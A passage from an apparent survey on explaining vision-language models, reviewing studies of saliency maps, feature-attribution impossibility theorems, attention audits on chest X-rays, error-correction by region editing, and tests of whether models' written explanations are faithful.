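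Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reply that a method may fail the check because of the images used. If an image contains only a single digit, a random network may also respond mainly to the digit, and a correct heatmap would then look the same for both networks. They made pairs of photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, in which only one determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both objects for a random network, so it passed the check it had failed before. Passing shows that a heatmap depends on the model, but not that it identifies the right regions.

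### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that some popular methods cannot guarantee correct conclusions about how a model responds to changes. The theorems cover methods with two properties:

- Complete: the scores of all features add up to the output for this input minus the average output for a baseline, such as a black image.
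- Linear: if the model only adds up separate functions of single features, each feature gets the score that its own function would get alone.

Integrated Gradients has both properties. So does SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features.

Suppose a user wants to know whether slightly brightening a patch would affect the output, and applies some rule to the patch's score. Sensitivity is the chance that the rule detects an effect when there is one, and specificity is the chance that it reports none when there is none, each for the model on which the rule does worst. The main theorem states that

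specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Flipping a coin already achieves this limit, because both are then 0.5. No rule based on the score alone can guarantee anything better.

For example, suppose a model's only input is the brightness of a patch, which is 0.5 in the image and 0 in the baseline. By completeness, the score equals the output at 0.5 minus the output at 0. If the output is 0.4 at brightness 0 and 0.9 at every brightness between 0.4 and 0.6, the score is 0.5, although a small change in brightness has no effect. If instead the output climbs steeply between 0.4 and 0.6 but is the same at 0.5 and 0, the score is zero, although a small change has a large effect. Both scores correctly give the effect of turning the patch black, and they mislead only someone who uses them to predict the effect of a different change.

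The theorem is a worst-case result for model classes rich enough to contain such examples, as neural networks usually are, so it does not show that every SHAP heatmap is wrong. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also ran experiments on three small image collections. SHAP, Integrated Gradients and the simpler methods, including plain gradients, predicted the effects of changing single pixels only about as well as guessing. But a single pixel rarely matters much, so this is a harsh test for heatmaps meant to identify whole regions.

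The theorems don't apply to attention maps, Grad-CAM, mask optimization and region search, because these methods are not in general complete and linear. This doesn't guarantee that they are reliable. Bilodeau and colleagues note that nobody had established mathematically when methods that alter the image are reliable.

Two options remain open. Gradients can reliably detect an effect if the change in question is small enough. For larger changes, the user can query the model directly. If the output never changes more than L times as fast as the input, n random queries detect an effect of at least ε within a distance δ with

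sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

and no false alarms. With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, each query has a 40% chance of success, so five queries detect the effect 92% of the time. The cost grows exponentially with the number of features that may change together, and for ten pixels the paper estimates about 20,000 queries. It is therefore much cheaper to test one precise suspicion, such as whether an answer depends on a marker.

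### An audit of heatmaps for chest X-rays

*Attention Without Grounding* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) applied several of these tests to six vision-language models: the medical model MedGemma-4B, two fine-tuned versions of it, the radiology model LLaVA-RAD, the chest X-ray model CheXagent and the general-purpose Qwen3-VL-8B. Grad-CAM heatmaps from two chest X-ray classifiers, DenseNet121 and ResNet50, served as controls. The X-rays came from three collections in which radiologists had marked the findings: 637 from PadChest and 300 from VinDr-CXR, both marked with boxes, and 643 from CheXlocalize, marked with detailed outlines.

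The first test measured how much of each box marking a finding in PadChest fell within the strongest tenth of the model's attention. For the original MedGemma, this was 3.7% for the true boxes, compared with 4.2% to 5.2% for boxes that the researchers had shifted, placed far away or resized at random. The attention was therefore no more concentrated on the marked findings than on other places.

In the second test, on CheXlocalize, no heatmap from a vision-language model had more than 22% of its total score inside the radiologists' outlines, but the DenseNet control's heatmap had only 20.9%. The control's highest point fell inside the outline for 37.5% of findings, 12.5 percentage points more often than in a shuffled comparison. For one fine-tuned MedGemma, the highest point of a map combining gradients and attention fell inside the outline for 39.7% of findings, 17.1 points above its shuffled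 comparison. Sadanandan and Behzadan count the classifiers as having passed and the vision-language models as having failed, but these figures don't support such a sharp contrast. The set also includes only eight cases of pneumothorax, too few to show much about that finding.

The third test is the most direct. The researchers covered one patch of the film at a time, 256 in all for most models, and measured how far the model's preference for its answer fell. They then computed the rank correlation between these effects and the attention on each patch. A value of 1 would mean that the patches with the most attention mattered most, and 0 would mean no relationship. These are the results for PadChest:

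| Model | Films | Correlation | 95% interval | Share of patch effects inside the boxes | Share of attention inside the boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma, original | 474 | −0.098 | −0.121 to −0.075 | 14.8% | 8.7% |
| MedGemma, some layers fine-tuned | 474 | −0.050 | −0.071 to −0.030 | 14.7% | 8.5% |
| MedGemma, all layers fine-tuned | 474 | −0.168 | −0.190 to −0.146 | 18.0% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 637 | −0.117 | −0.130 to −0.104 | 3.1% | 19.8% |
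| LLaVA-RAD | 637 | +0.137 | +0.117 to +0.156 | 0.5% | 6.6% |

The patches that affected MedGemma's answer were inside the radiologists' boxes more often than the patches it attended to. A doctor who judged the model by its attention map would therefore underestimate how much it used the marked findings. Qwen3-VL put much of its attention inside the boxes, but very little of the effect on its answer came from there, so its maps would look more reassuring than they should.

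LLaVA-RAD's positive correlation is not a success, because its attention correlated with effects that were nearly zero. The model gave the same answer with and without the film in 99.1% of cases. The 0.5% share inside the boxes is weaker evidence that it made little use of the film, since a model that relied on other parts of the film would also have a low share.

Other heatmap methods did no better for MedGemma. When Sadanandan and Behzadan used only the size of each patch's effect, regardless of its direction, the correlations for the original model were −0.263 for attention, −0.276 for Integrated Gradients and +0.010 for RISE.

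### How far the audit's conclusions reach

The most serious objection to the audit is that it judges heatmaps by the effect of covering one patch at a time, which misses evidence that is redundant or that counts only in combination. RISE also measures the effect of hiding parts of the image, but it hides many at once, and its maps were unrelated to the single-patch effects. Sadanandan and Behzadan attribute this to the models barely responding to random masking. Whatever the reason, the mismatch means that neither method can serve as an unquestioned standard.

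The controls don't show whether the test itself is at fault, because the audit doesn't report the correlation between heatmaps and patch effects for the classifiers. If Grad-CAM on DenseNet also had a correlation near zero, the problem would lie at least partly in the test. In the insertion test, DenseNet's heatmaps scored 0.690 and random rankings scored 0.666. This difference of 0.024 is statistically clear but small, and the audit also gives 0.024 as the upper limit for the vision-language models' differences.

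The negative sign also means little. A rank correlation of −0.1 explains about 1% of the variation in ranks, and on VinDr-CXR the correlations for the three MedGemma versions were slightly positive, between 0.05 and 0.06. Attention probably had almost no relationship with the patch effects, rather than pointing away from the important patches. None of the other fills tried on the covered patches produced a positive correlation.

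All the vision-language models in the audit had 8 billion parameters or fewer, so the results may not hold for larger ones. But *AnswerMap* supports the conclusion about attention. It used a different test, hiding eight squares at once in everyday photographs, and also found that attention in a Qwen3-VL model was a poor guide to which regions mattered. Occlusion and the band method did far better. The second premise of the argument for heatmaps, that a tool can show which regions an answer depends on, therefore has better support for methods that test how the model responds to changes than for attention.

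CheXagent does not expose its attention, so Sadanandan and Behzadan tested its dependence on the marked findings without a heatmap. They covered either the radiologist's box or a random box of the same size and compared how much the model's preference for its answer fell. On VinDr-CXR, covering the radiologist's box with gray lowered the preference by 0.568 more than covering the random one, and blurring gave a difference of 0.692. On PadChest, the difference was only 0.038, with an interval from −0.025 to 0.100. The model depended on the marked region in one collection but not detectably in the other, so a hospital could not assume that a result from one collection would hold for its own images.

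## Whether the regions reveal or repair wrong answers

A heatmap may correctly show that a model's "Yes" depended on a thin line at the lung's edge, and the "Yes" may still be wrong, because a fold of skin can look much like the edge of a collapsed lung. The fourth premise of the argument for heatmaps is that answers resting on proper evidence are likelier to be right. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

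odds(right | proper region) = odds(right) × P(proper region | right) ÷ P(proper region | wrong).

If a model relies on the proper region equally often for its right and wrong answers, knowing that it used that region doesn't help a reader tell which answers are wrong, even if the heatmap is perfectly faithful.

### Four combinations of region and answer

Researchers have found examples of every combination of right or wrong region with right or wrong answer:

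- Right region, right answer: in a counting question from Xing and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5 relied on the relevant part of the picture and gave the right number.
- Right region, wrong answer: Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, asked the model PaliGemma whether a dog was wearing a collar. Its attention was concentrated on the dog, which had a collar, but it answered "No".
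- Wrong region, right answer: in another of Xing and colleagues' counting questions, LLaVA-1.5 gave the right number while relying on irrelevant parts of the picture.
- Wrong region, wrong answer: asked for the color of a flower, LLaVA-OneVision relied on the pistil at the center instead of the petals and answered "yellow".

A user who accepted only answers with sensible regions would rightly reject the answer about the flower's color, but would also accept the wrong answer about the collar and reject a correct count.

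Xing and colleagues drew 100 questions at random and judged by eye whether each heatmap highlighted what a person would expect, to see how this related to whether the answer was correct. All three models tended to answer questions about the whole scene correctly, with plausible heatmaps. They often answered spatial and reasoning questions wrongly, even when the heatmap highlighted the right region. LLaVA-OneVision's regions looked better on most kinds of question, but this did not necessarily make it more accurate. Cambrian counted well even though it often relied on regions that looked irrelevant.

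Xing and colleagues call this analysis subjective, and it is also small. The 100 questions were of five kinds. If they were evenly spread, there were about 20 of each, and a rate of 50% for one kind would have a margin of error of about 22 points. The good result for whole-scene questions is weak evidence, because almost any heatmap looks plausible when the whole scene is relevant. The analysis does establish that a model can highlight a sensible region and answer wrongly, or highlight a poor one and answer correctly, but it is too small to estimate the ratio in Bayes' rule.

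### Attending to the evidence and still answering wrongly

*Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied the second combination on a larger scale. The researchers used questions for which people had marked the evidence in the image, and compared the attention on image tokens inside and outside the marked region. In the deeper layers of several model families, tokens inside the region received much more attention, whether the model's answer was right or wrong. Some wrong answers were refusals, even though the image contained the evidence. In another wrong answer, the model linked the word "logitech" to "nano receiver", probably because the two often occur together in its training text.

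*Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) describes a similar pattern for pictures that contradict common knowledge, such as an animal with three legs. Qwen2.5-VL-7B attended to the altered detail and still answered wrongly. The paper attributes the error to the language prior.

Both studies measured attention, so the models may have attended to evidence that their answers did not depend on. The word "seeing" therefore overstates what *Seeing but Not Believing* observed, and the study does not show how often a faithful heatmap would highlight the right region when the answer is wrong.

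The pattern may also be less common in medicine. In *How Do Medical MLLMs Fail?*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) worked with three doctors to write roughly 28,000 questions on 13,962 medical images with marked regions. They divided the average attention inside each region by the average over the whole image. In all eight medical models, this ratio was lower for medical images than for everyday photographs. LLaVA-1.5, a general-purpose model, also attended poorly to the marked regions in medical images, so the problem seems to lie in the combination of model and medical image, not in medical models as such.

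When an answer is wrong, a developer would want to know whether the evidence was missing inside the model or was present but unused. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) proposes a test for questions such as "What is the color of the car?" It checks whether the model's internal vectors locate the car and favor the correct color over other colors. If they do both and the answer is still wrong, the failure came after the model encoded the evidence.

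Attention seems less useful for this kind of diagnosis. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (2026) trained small classifiers to distinguish failures of visual evidence from cases where the model did not know the thing shown. Across four models, classifiers that used visual features averaged 97.3 out of 100 on a measure combining precision and recall, while those that used attention averaged 67.1.

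### Whether sharp attention predicts a right answer

Many people treat a sharp attention map as a sign that the answer is trustworthy. Mann and colleagues tested this belief on three open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters: LLaVA-1.5, PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL. They measured the shape of the attention in two ways. One was its entropy,

H = −Σₛ pₛ log pₛ,

where pₛ is the share of the image attention that falls on patch s. Entropy is low when a few patches receive most of the attention. The other measure was the number of separate clusters, beyond the first, among the most attended patches.

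They then correlated both measures with whether the answer was right, over 3,090 questions: 1,000 on whether an object was present, 2,000 on counting and spatial relations, and 90 open-ended ones. The correlation was −0.012 for entropy (95% interval −0.047 to 0.024) and 0.001 for clusters (−0.034 to 0.036). Even the strongest correlation within these intervals would explain only about 0.2% of the variation in correctness. A classifier trained on labeled answers to tell right from wrong, using 11 features of the attention, was correct 52% to 55% of the time, where chance is about 50%.

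On the object questions, Mann and colleagues compared attention with other signals that might separate right answers from wrong ones. These are the AUROCs:

| Signal | LLaVA-1.5-7B | PaliGemma-3B | Qwen2-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of the attention | 0.503 | 0.505 | 0.501 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.541 | 0.554 | 0.532 |
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.782 | 0.808 | 0.793 |
| Hidden-state probe | 0.956 | 0.738 | 0.971 |

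The researchers measured agreement by having the model answer each question ten times with some randomness and taking the share of samples that gave the most common answer. When all ten agreed, the answer was right 90.8% of the time. This method takes ten times as much computing but needs no access to the model's internals, so it also works for closed models that allow random sampling. It cannot catch an error that the model makes every time.

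The hidden-state probe uses the model's internal vector at one layer to predict whether the answer will be right. It takes almost no compute to run, but training it requires answers already marked right or wrong. Here, the training and test questions came from the same benchmark, so the high scores may not carry over to a new hospital or a new kind of question.

The probes' scores also vary a lot with the model, the task and the type of probe. In LLaVA-1.5, the best hidden-state probe scored 0.956, but a simple linear probe on the final state scored 0.620. Across four benchmarks, probes beat the answer's probability in only 7 of 12 comparisons. For PaliGemma on general questions about photographs, the answer's probability had an AUROC of 0.892, compared with 0.795 for the probe. The answer's probability can therefore be a good signal of whether the answer is correct, and its poor results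 in the table may be specific to object questions designed to provoke hallucinations.

### How something can be necessary and still not predict correctness

Mann and colleagues also found that masking the 30% of patches with the most attention lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points in LLaVA-1.5 and 11.3 in PaliGemma. They compared these results with unmasked images, not with images missing the same number of random patches, so some of the drop may reflect general damage to the picture. Even if the whole drop came from losing evidence, it would not conflict with the near-zero correlations.

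Suppose a model examines 100 films and relies equally on the lung's edge in every one. It interprets the edge correctly in 80 films and wrongly in 20. If we hide the edge, the model has to guess and gets only 50 right, so seeing the edge adds 30 percentage points of accuracy. But the heatmaps highlight the edge equally whether the answer is right or wrong, so using them to identify wrong answers gives an AUROC of 0.5, which is no better than chance. Masking shows how much the model depends on the edge, but to predict which answers are wrong, we need something that differs between right and wrong answers while the edge is visible.

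A correlation can also vanish because opposite effects cancel. Mann and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5's attention was near-perfect in about 15% of the failures they sampled. It was scattered in about 22% of the correct cases, mostly on questions about the whole scene, such as whether it was a rainy day. Sharp attention might therefore be a sign of a correct answer for one kind of question and irrelevant for another. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the AUROCs in the table come only from questions about objects and are still about 0.5.

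The researchers attribute this to the model selecting visual features first and interpreting them later. In one photograph of three baseball players, LLaVA-1.5's attention formed three separate clusters, but the model answered "Four" with a probability of 0.92. Attention moves information between positions in the sequence. Other parts of each layer then transform that information, and an error there can leave the attention map unchanged. At the layer where visual information had the most effect, those other parts supplied 48% to 82% of the growth in the correct answer's lead over competing answers.

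Mann and colleagues also offer a more specific explanation, that attention locks onto features early and then becomes detached from the words the model is forming. This fits LLaVA-1.5. But they report that PaliGemma does not behave this way, and its attention was just as uninformative, so this explanation cannot account for uninformative attention in general.

### What a test of faithful heatmaps would require

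These results concern how sharp attention is, not where it falls, and a perfectly sharp map can still highlight something irrelevant, such as a printed marker. Attention also isn't a faithful heatmap of what the answer depends on. Mann and colleagues' findings are therefore a good reason not to use sharpness as a sign of reliability, but they don't settle whether an answer is more likely to be right when a faithful heatmap highlights the proper evidence.

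Another result suggests that the location of attention contains some information about whether an answer is correct. A network trained on the full attention maps from all 32 layers of LLaVA-1.5 predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.725. However, the network may have learned which kinds of picture or question are hard, rather than whether LLaVA-1.5 attended to the right thing.

A direct test would need, for each of the model's answers, a heatmap from a method that has passed tests of faithfulness, a region that experts marked as proper evidence without seeing the model's answer, and the correct answer. Researchers could then compute the share of the heatmap that falls inside the marked region and use AUROC to measure how well that share predicts correctness. *Seeing but Not Believing* had marked regions and correct answers, but used attention instead of a method that has passed such tests.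 Jiang and colleagues covered the regions that radiologists had marked, which is a proper intervention, but they compared whole models instead of examining which individual answers were right.

The result would probably depend on why a model makes mistakes. Suppose it relies on the proper region for 90% of its right answers. Suppose also that half of its wrong answers come from shortcuts, and 10% of those rely on the proper region, while the other half come from misreading the right place, and 90% of those rely on it. Then 50% of all wrong answers rely on the proper region, so finding that an answer relies on it multiplies the odds that the answer is right by 0.9 ÷ 0.5 = 1.8. On the ward where 15% of Lingshu's alarms would be correct, about 25% of the alarms that relied on the proper region would be correct. If all the errors were misreadings, the figure would stay at 15%, because right and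 wrong answers would rely on the proper region equally often.

### Removing the regions that cause an error

Removing a region that causes a wrong answer may correct the answer. When Chen and colleagues used EAGLE to remove the head of a fork, the model then recognized a spoon. In another case, LLaVA-1.5 reported a snowboard because of a surfboard in the picture.

Chen and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-4B on yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present. When each method could remove at most 10% of the regions, EAGLE corrected about twice as many errors as the best rival method in each model. This is good evidence that EAGLE finds regions that affect the answer. The correction procedure cannot make a deployed model more accurate, because someone must already know which answers are wrong. The test also included only errors, so it doesn't show how often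 the procedure would turn a right answer into a wrong one. The researchers state that their main aim is to explain hallucinations, not to prevent them.

The edited images are also unusual. Qwen2.5-VL at first failed to report a truck in one photograph. After EAGLE removed some regions, the model's answer included the truck, partly hidden by "a large black shape that appears to be edited into the photo".

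### Cropping to the right region

Cropping can be used without knowing whether an answer is wrong. If a model attends to the right region but processes it too coarsely, enlarging that region should help. *MLLMs Know Where to Look* (2025) pursued this idea for small details in everyday images. Liu, Yu and colleagues cite its finding that models attend to the right regions in such images.

Cropping medical images made answers worse. In *Why Does Grounding Hurt Medical VQA?*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) had models draw a box around the relevant organ and then answer using only the contents of the box. GPT-5.5's accuracy on closed-ended questions, which have a yes-or-no or one-word answer, fell from 80.1% to 70.6%. The boxes were poor, with an average overlap with the correct box of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.10 for a box that is always in the center. For the smallest quarter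 of targets, the overlap was 0.056. When the question named a side, GPT-5.1 put the box in the wrong half of the image in 42 of 56 cases.

The researchers then replaced the models' boxes with the correct ones. These are the results for the closed-ended questions in a set of 589 questions about anatomy:

| Model | Accuracy with the full image | Accuracy with the correct crop |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.8% | 66.8% |
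| Gemini 3 Flash | 78.3% | 66.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.7% | 64.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 60.9% | 59.9% |

The correct crop showed the models only the marked organ, and 33% to 40% of their answers were still wrong. No attention map gives evidence this strong that a model can use the right region and still answer wrongly. Cropping caused some of the errors, since every model did better with the full image. Chen, Shi and colleagues think the models needed the surrounding anatomy, for instance to tell left from right, but they acknowledge that the smaller field of view or the unfamiliar look of a cropped scan could also explain the drop. The boxes also marked whole organs, not the diseased spot within them.

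Another experiment by the same researchers provides a further test of whether better localization leads to better answers. They trained several versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the same 7,765 medical questions and answers. One version was also trained to draw the correct boxes, and another to draw randomly shuffled ones. The average overlap with the correct boxes was 0.39 for the first version and 0.02 for the second, but their accuracy on closed-ended questions was similar, at 78.4% and 79.7%. Two training runs without any boxes reached 77.1% and 80.1%, so a difference this small could be chance. Training the model to locate the right organ therefore did not measurably improve its closed-ended answers.

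### Highlighting regions and blocking attention

Highlighting a region keeps the rest of the image visible. *Seeing but Not Believing* presents a method that darkens the parts of an image that receive little attention from the model. It uses about 100 examples with marked evidence to find the layers whose attention best matches the marks. For a new question, it averages the attention from those layers, removes isolated spikes, smooths the result and dims the low-attention areas by up to half. The model then answers from the dimmed image.

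The researchers tested eight models on four sets of questions about text in documents, receipts, infographics and photographs. The share of exactly correct answers rose by 5.67 percentage points on average. The gain was largest in LLaVA-NeXT-7B, from 38.5% to 49.6%, and smallest in InternVL3.5-14B, from 79.3% to 82.9%. The method treats every question alike, so these gains are net of any right answers it turned into wrong ones.

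The paper concludes that models contain reliable evidence that they fail to use. The four models that used their own attention for the highlighting support this conclusion, with an average gain of 5.5 points. For the four LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL models, the highlighting came from Qwen2.5-VL's attention, so their gains don't show that they had located the evidence themselves. Reading a line of text is a favorable case for the method because the evidence is small and confined to one place. The cropping results give reason to doubt that the method would help as much with scans, where context matters.

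Liu, Yu and colleagues developed a method for medical images that leaves the image unchanged. At one layer of HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, they prevented the question's tokens from drawing on image tokens that received little attention. Average accuracy on four medical benchmarks rose from 65.3% to 68.4%. Most of the gain came from pathology questions, where accuracy rose from 60.7% to 67.6%, while accuracy on one radiology benchmark rose only from 76.5% to 76.9%. On a separate collection, accuracy rose from 74.2% to 80.2% for X-rays but did not improve for ultrasound.

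They argue that such gains would occur only if poor use of the right regions were a limiting factor. But when they varied how much of the image to block, from the weakest 30% of the attention to the weakest 90%, average accuracy stayed between 68.0% and 68.5%. If the gain came from confining the model to the right region, we would expect the size of that region to matter more. Removing some image tokens may help for other reasons, such as reducing noise.

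Five clinicians also compared attention maps from before and after the change for 20 cases, without knowing which was which, and found the new map more reasonable and trustworthy 76% of the time. This shows that the new maps are more plausible to clinicians, but it doesn't show that they are more faithful to what the model relies on.

### Comparing outputs with and without the image

Several methods from 2026 try to correct an answer while the model is writing it. They compute what the model would write with and without the image and steer it away from words it would produce either way. *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes SAFE, which computes nearly the same log ratio as Xing and colleagues and lowers the probability of words for which the ratio stays small. SAFE applies this penalty most strongly early in the answer and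 roughly doubles the computation required.

With LLaVA-1.5-7B, SAFE improved results on some tests and worsened them on others. On MMHal-Bench, a set of 96 open-ended questions, it raised the overall score from 1.54 to 3.55 and cut the share of responses with hallucinations from 75% to 44%. A single language model graded the responses, and the researchers warn that it may favor cautious answers. On questions about whether an object is present, accuracy rose from 86.7% to 89.0% when the absent objects were chosen at random, but fell from 83.6% to 82.6% when they were chosen to be misleading. On college-level science questions, SAFE scored 23%, compared with 32% for ordinary sampling. Penalizing the language prior probably lowers accuracy when the answer requires knowledge that is not in the picture.

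The log ratio is also a weak signal of hallucination. In captions for 50 photographs, it separated hallucinated words from others with an AUROC of 0.588. The researchers present this as better than the entropy of the model's predictions (0.380) and its confidence (0.401). But a signal that scores below 0.5 can be reversed, and reversed entropy would score 0.620, higher than the log ratio. A word's dependence on the image is therefore far from enough to show that the word is correct.

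*DICA* (Yang, Wang and Zhang, 2026) combines a similar comparison with a measure of attention. It intervenes when the output's dependence on the image drops or when attention suddenly spreads out. On one set of object questions, it raised accuracy from 83.8% to 89.2% in LLaVA-1.5 and from 84.9% to 87.4% in Qwen-VL. An older method, OPERA, reached 89.2% and 87.3% on the same questions, so DICA's improvement over existing methods was negligible there.

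Mann and colleagues found that attention entropy does not predict correctness, yet DICA uses it to improve accuracy. Removing the part of DICA that responds to spreading attention lowered its accuracy in LLaVA-1.5 by 2.7 points, to 86.5%. The findings may differ because Mann and colleagues compared the level of entropy across questions, whereas DICA responds to jumps within a single answer. The correction may also help even when a jump is not a sign of error. Researchers could test these explanations by applying the same correction at random moments.

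Training can reduce errors without making the model more dependent on the image. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to distinguish examples that are easy to confuse. On 400 medical questions, the share of confidently wrong responses fell by 57%, from about 14% to 6% (a drop of 8.0 points, with a 95% interval from 4.25 to 11.75). Yet removing the image did not measurably lower the accuracy of any version, before or after training.

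Wrong answers can also be corrected without using regions. In *HalluScope*, Jin, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a second model to mark the faulty words in an answer, classify the error and explain in writing how to correct it. When the original model received this diagnosis, its accuracy rose from 68.8% to 81.2% for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 33.0% to 50.3% for LLaVA-1.5-7B. However, the diagnosing models are unreliable, with an F1 score of only about 0.64 on a benchmark for locating hallucinated words, so a user could not assume that an unmarked answer was correct.

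## Whether a model can say in words what it relied on

A heatmap can show that a model relied on the edge of a lung, but not whether the feature it used was the outline of a collapsed lung or a fold of skin. A written explanation can name the feature. Such explanations are also easy to get. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) notes that gradient-based methods are nearly impossible to apply to many proprietary language models, while anyone can ask a model for its reasons. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, add that users can ask follow-up questions. Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, cite research suggesting that human-like language itself makes people rely on AI systems more.

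But a sentence can name a feature that had no effect on the answer. Kayser and colleagues built a chest X-ray model that first predicts a finding and then writes an explanation based on the image and the prediction. It learned to write these explanations from sentences in radiologists' reports, so it could cite the evidence a radiologist would cite even if its own prediction didn't depend on that evidence. Deletion and insertion tests can't check such an explanation directly, because a sentence doesn't rank the regions of the image. Researchers first have to turn its claims into changes they can make to the image.

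### Editing the evidence that an explanation cites

One way to do this is to edit the feature that the explanation names. Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing*, automated the procedure:

1. They ask the model a question about an image and then, in the same conversation, ask for the reason for its answer.
2. A language model extracts the two most important visual features that the explanation cites.
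3. An image editor changes the first feature and is told to leave the rest of the picture alone.
4. Software outlines the object concerned and compares the two pictures. The edit is valid only if more than 10% of the pixels inside the outline changed and fewer than 30% of those outside it did.
5. They ask the question and the reason again, and a language model judges whether the new answer and the new explanation fit the edited image. They then edit the second feature in the already edited picture and repeat the test.

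A response scores 1 if both the answer and the explanation fit, and 0 otherwise. In one example, a model cited a racket's strings as the reason for its answer. The editor replaced the strings with a solid, paddle-like surface, but the model gave the same answer and still referred to strings. Ding and colleagues suggest that it either misread the edited image or relied on its prior.

A model's answer can validly stay the same after part of the image is removed. If a model recognizes a car by its headlights, tires and windshield, removing the headlights leaves enough evidence for "car". The new explanation may cite the tires and windshield, but it fails if it still cites the headlights. Allowing for this also avoids a weakness of the hallucinated visual reasoning rate, which penalizes a true statement about the image if the answer stays the same after the whole image is swapped.

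The rule is sensible, but it limits what a pass can show. Suppose a model recognizes the car only by its outline and cites the headlights because people often do. If the headlights were then removed, it might answer "car" again and cite the tires. It would score 1, although neither feature had affected its answer. A pass in which the answer changes as the edit requires is stronger evidence, because the answer then depended on what the editor changed. Ding and colleagues state that a pass shows only that the test found no inconsistency, and does not prove that the explanation reflects the model's internal causal process.

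A failure can also have more than one possible cause. When the editor replaced a rugby ball with a round soccer ball, one model still answered "rugby" and described the ball as oval. The model may have based its first answer on other parts of the scene, in which case its first explanation was unfaithful. Or it may have relied on the ball both times and misidentified the new one. Either way, a user who trusted the second explanation would be misled about the image.

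The researchers tested six models on 300 pairs of images and questions: 160 about everyday scenes, 80 about driving and 60 about spatial relations. The table gives the average scores:

| Model | All | Everyday scenes | Driving | Spatial relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| GLM-4.6V-106B | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
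| Pixtral-12B | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.22 |

A score of 0.60 doesn't mean that 60% of the explanations were faithful, since some passes involve features that never mattered and some failures happen because the model misread the image. The driving scores are also imprecise, with a 95% interval of 0.54 to 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model's explanation determines the edits used to test it, so some models may have faced harder tests than others.

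After the first edit, 62% of Gemma3's answers fit the new image, but only 46% of its explanations did. So in at least 16% of cases, the answer fit the new image but the explanation relied on something no longer there.

The scores depend on the language model that extracts the features and judges the responses. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.60 to 0.61 when Qwen3-235B did this work and 0.53 to 0.54 when GPT-5.2 did, so a difference of 0.03 or 0.04 between two models means little. Changing the image editor changed scores by only about 0.01. Two people also judged 100 of the edits that Qwen3-235B had scored. They agreed with each other on 88, and the automated score matched their shared verdict on 83 of those. The automated judge therefore agrees with people about as often as they agree with each other.

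Ding and colleagues also examined whether the edited images could be useful for training. They asked Qwen3-VL-8B how many wheel axles a vehicle had in each of 48 driving images. Its accuracy was 69.0% on the originals and 34.5% on the edited versions, so the edited images gave it more to learn from. After fine-tuning, its attention maps looked more concentrated on the axles. The researchers didn't measure whether its explanations had become more faithful, and a more concentrated attention map is poor evidence that they had.

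### Predicting the effect of missing evidence

A doctor may want to know whether another scan would change the model's answer. A model that can describe what its answer depends on should be able to tell them. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim, 2026) tested this by withholding one of two inputs. The model gave an answer, predicted the answer it would give with both inputs, and stated whether the evidence it had was sufficient. The researchers then supplied the missing input and compared the model's new answer with what it had said.

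They tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on four tasks. In the first, the inputs were a film's plot summary and its poster, and the model had to list the film's genres. Two mathematical tasks presented the same problem as text and as a picture. The fourth used 55 driving questions and divided a car's six cameras into two groups of three. Each task had 20 settings, one for each model and each missing input. These are the medians:

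| Task | Predicted change | Actual change | Inputs called insufficient | Changed answers flagged in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film genres | 9.6% | 70.1% | 11.6% | 13.9% |
| Parity of a function | 0.0% | 7.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Maximum flow in a graph | 0.0% | 34.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Driving questions | 1.8% | 28.7% | 16.5% | 58.6% |

Answers changed more often than the models predicted in 78 of the 80 settings. In the other two, no answer changed. Javadov and colleagues conclude that models systematically overstate how sufficient the available evidence is.

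The gap between the first two columns probably exaggerates the failure. Suppose restoring three cameras will change 29 of 100 answers, but the model can't predict which ones. Its current answer is still its best prediction for each question, so it would predict no changes even with a perfect estimate of its own error rate. The statements about sufficiency are a fairer test, because such a model could still report that its evidence was insufficient. When models did report this, the missing input changed the answer in a median of 77.6% of cases for films and 100% for driving. But they reported it too rarely. In the median setting, 41% of the driving answers that changed had come with a claim that the evidence was sufficient.

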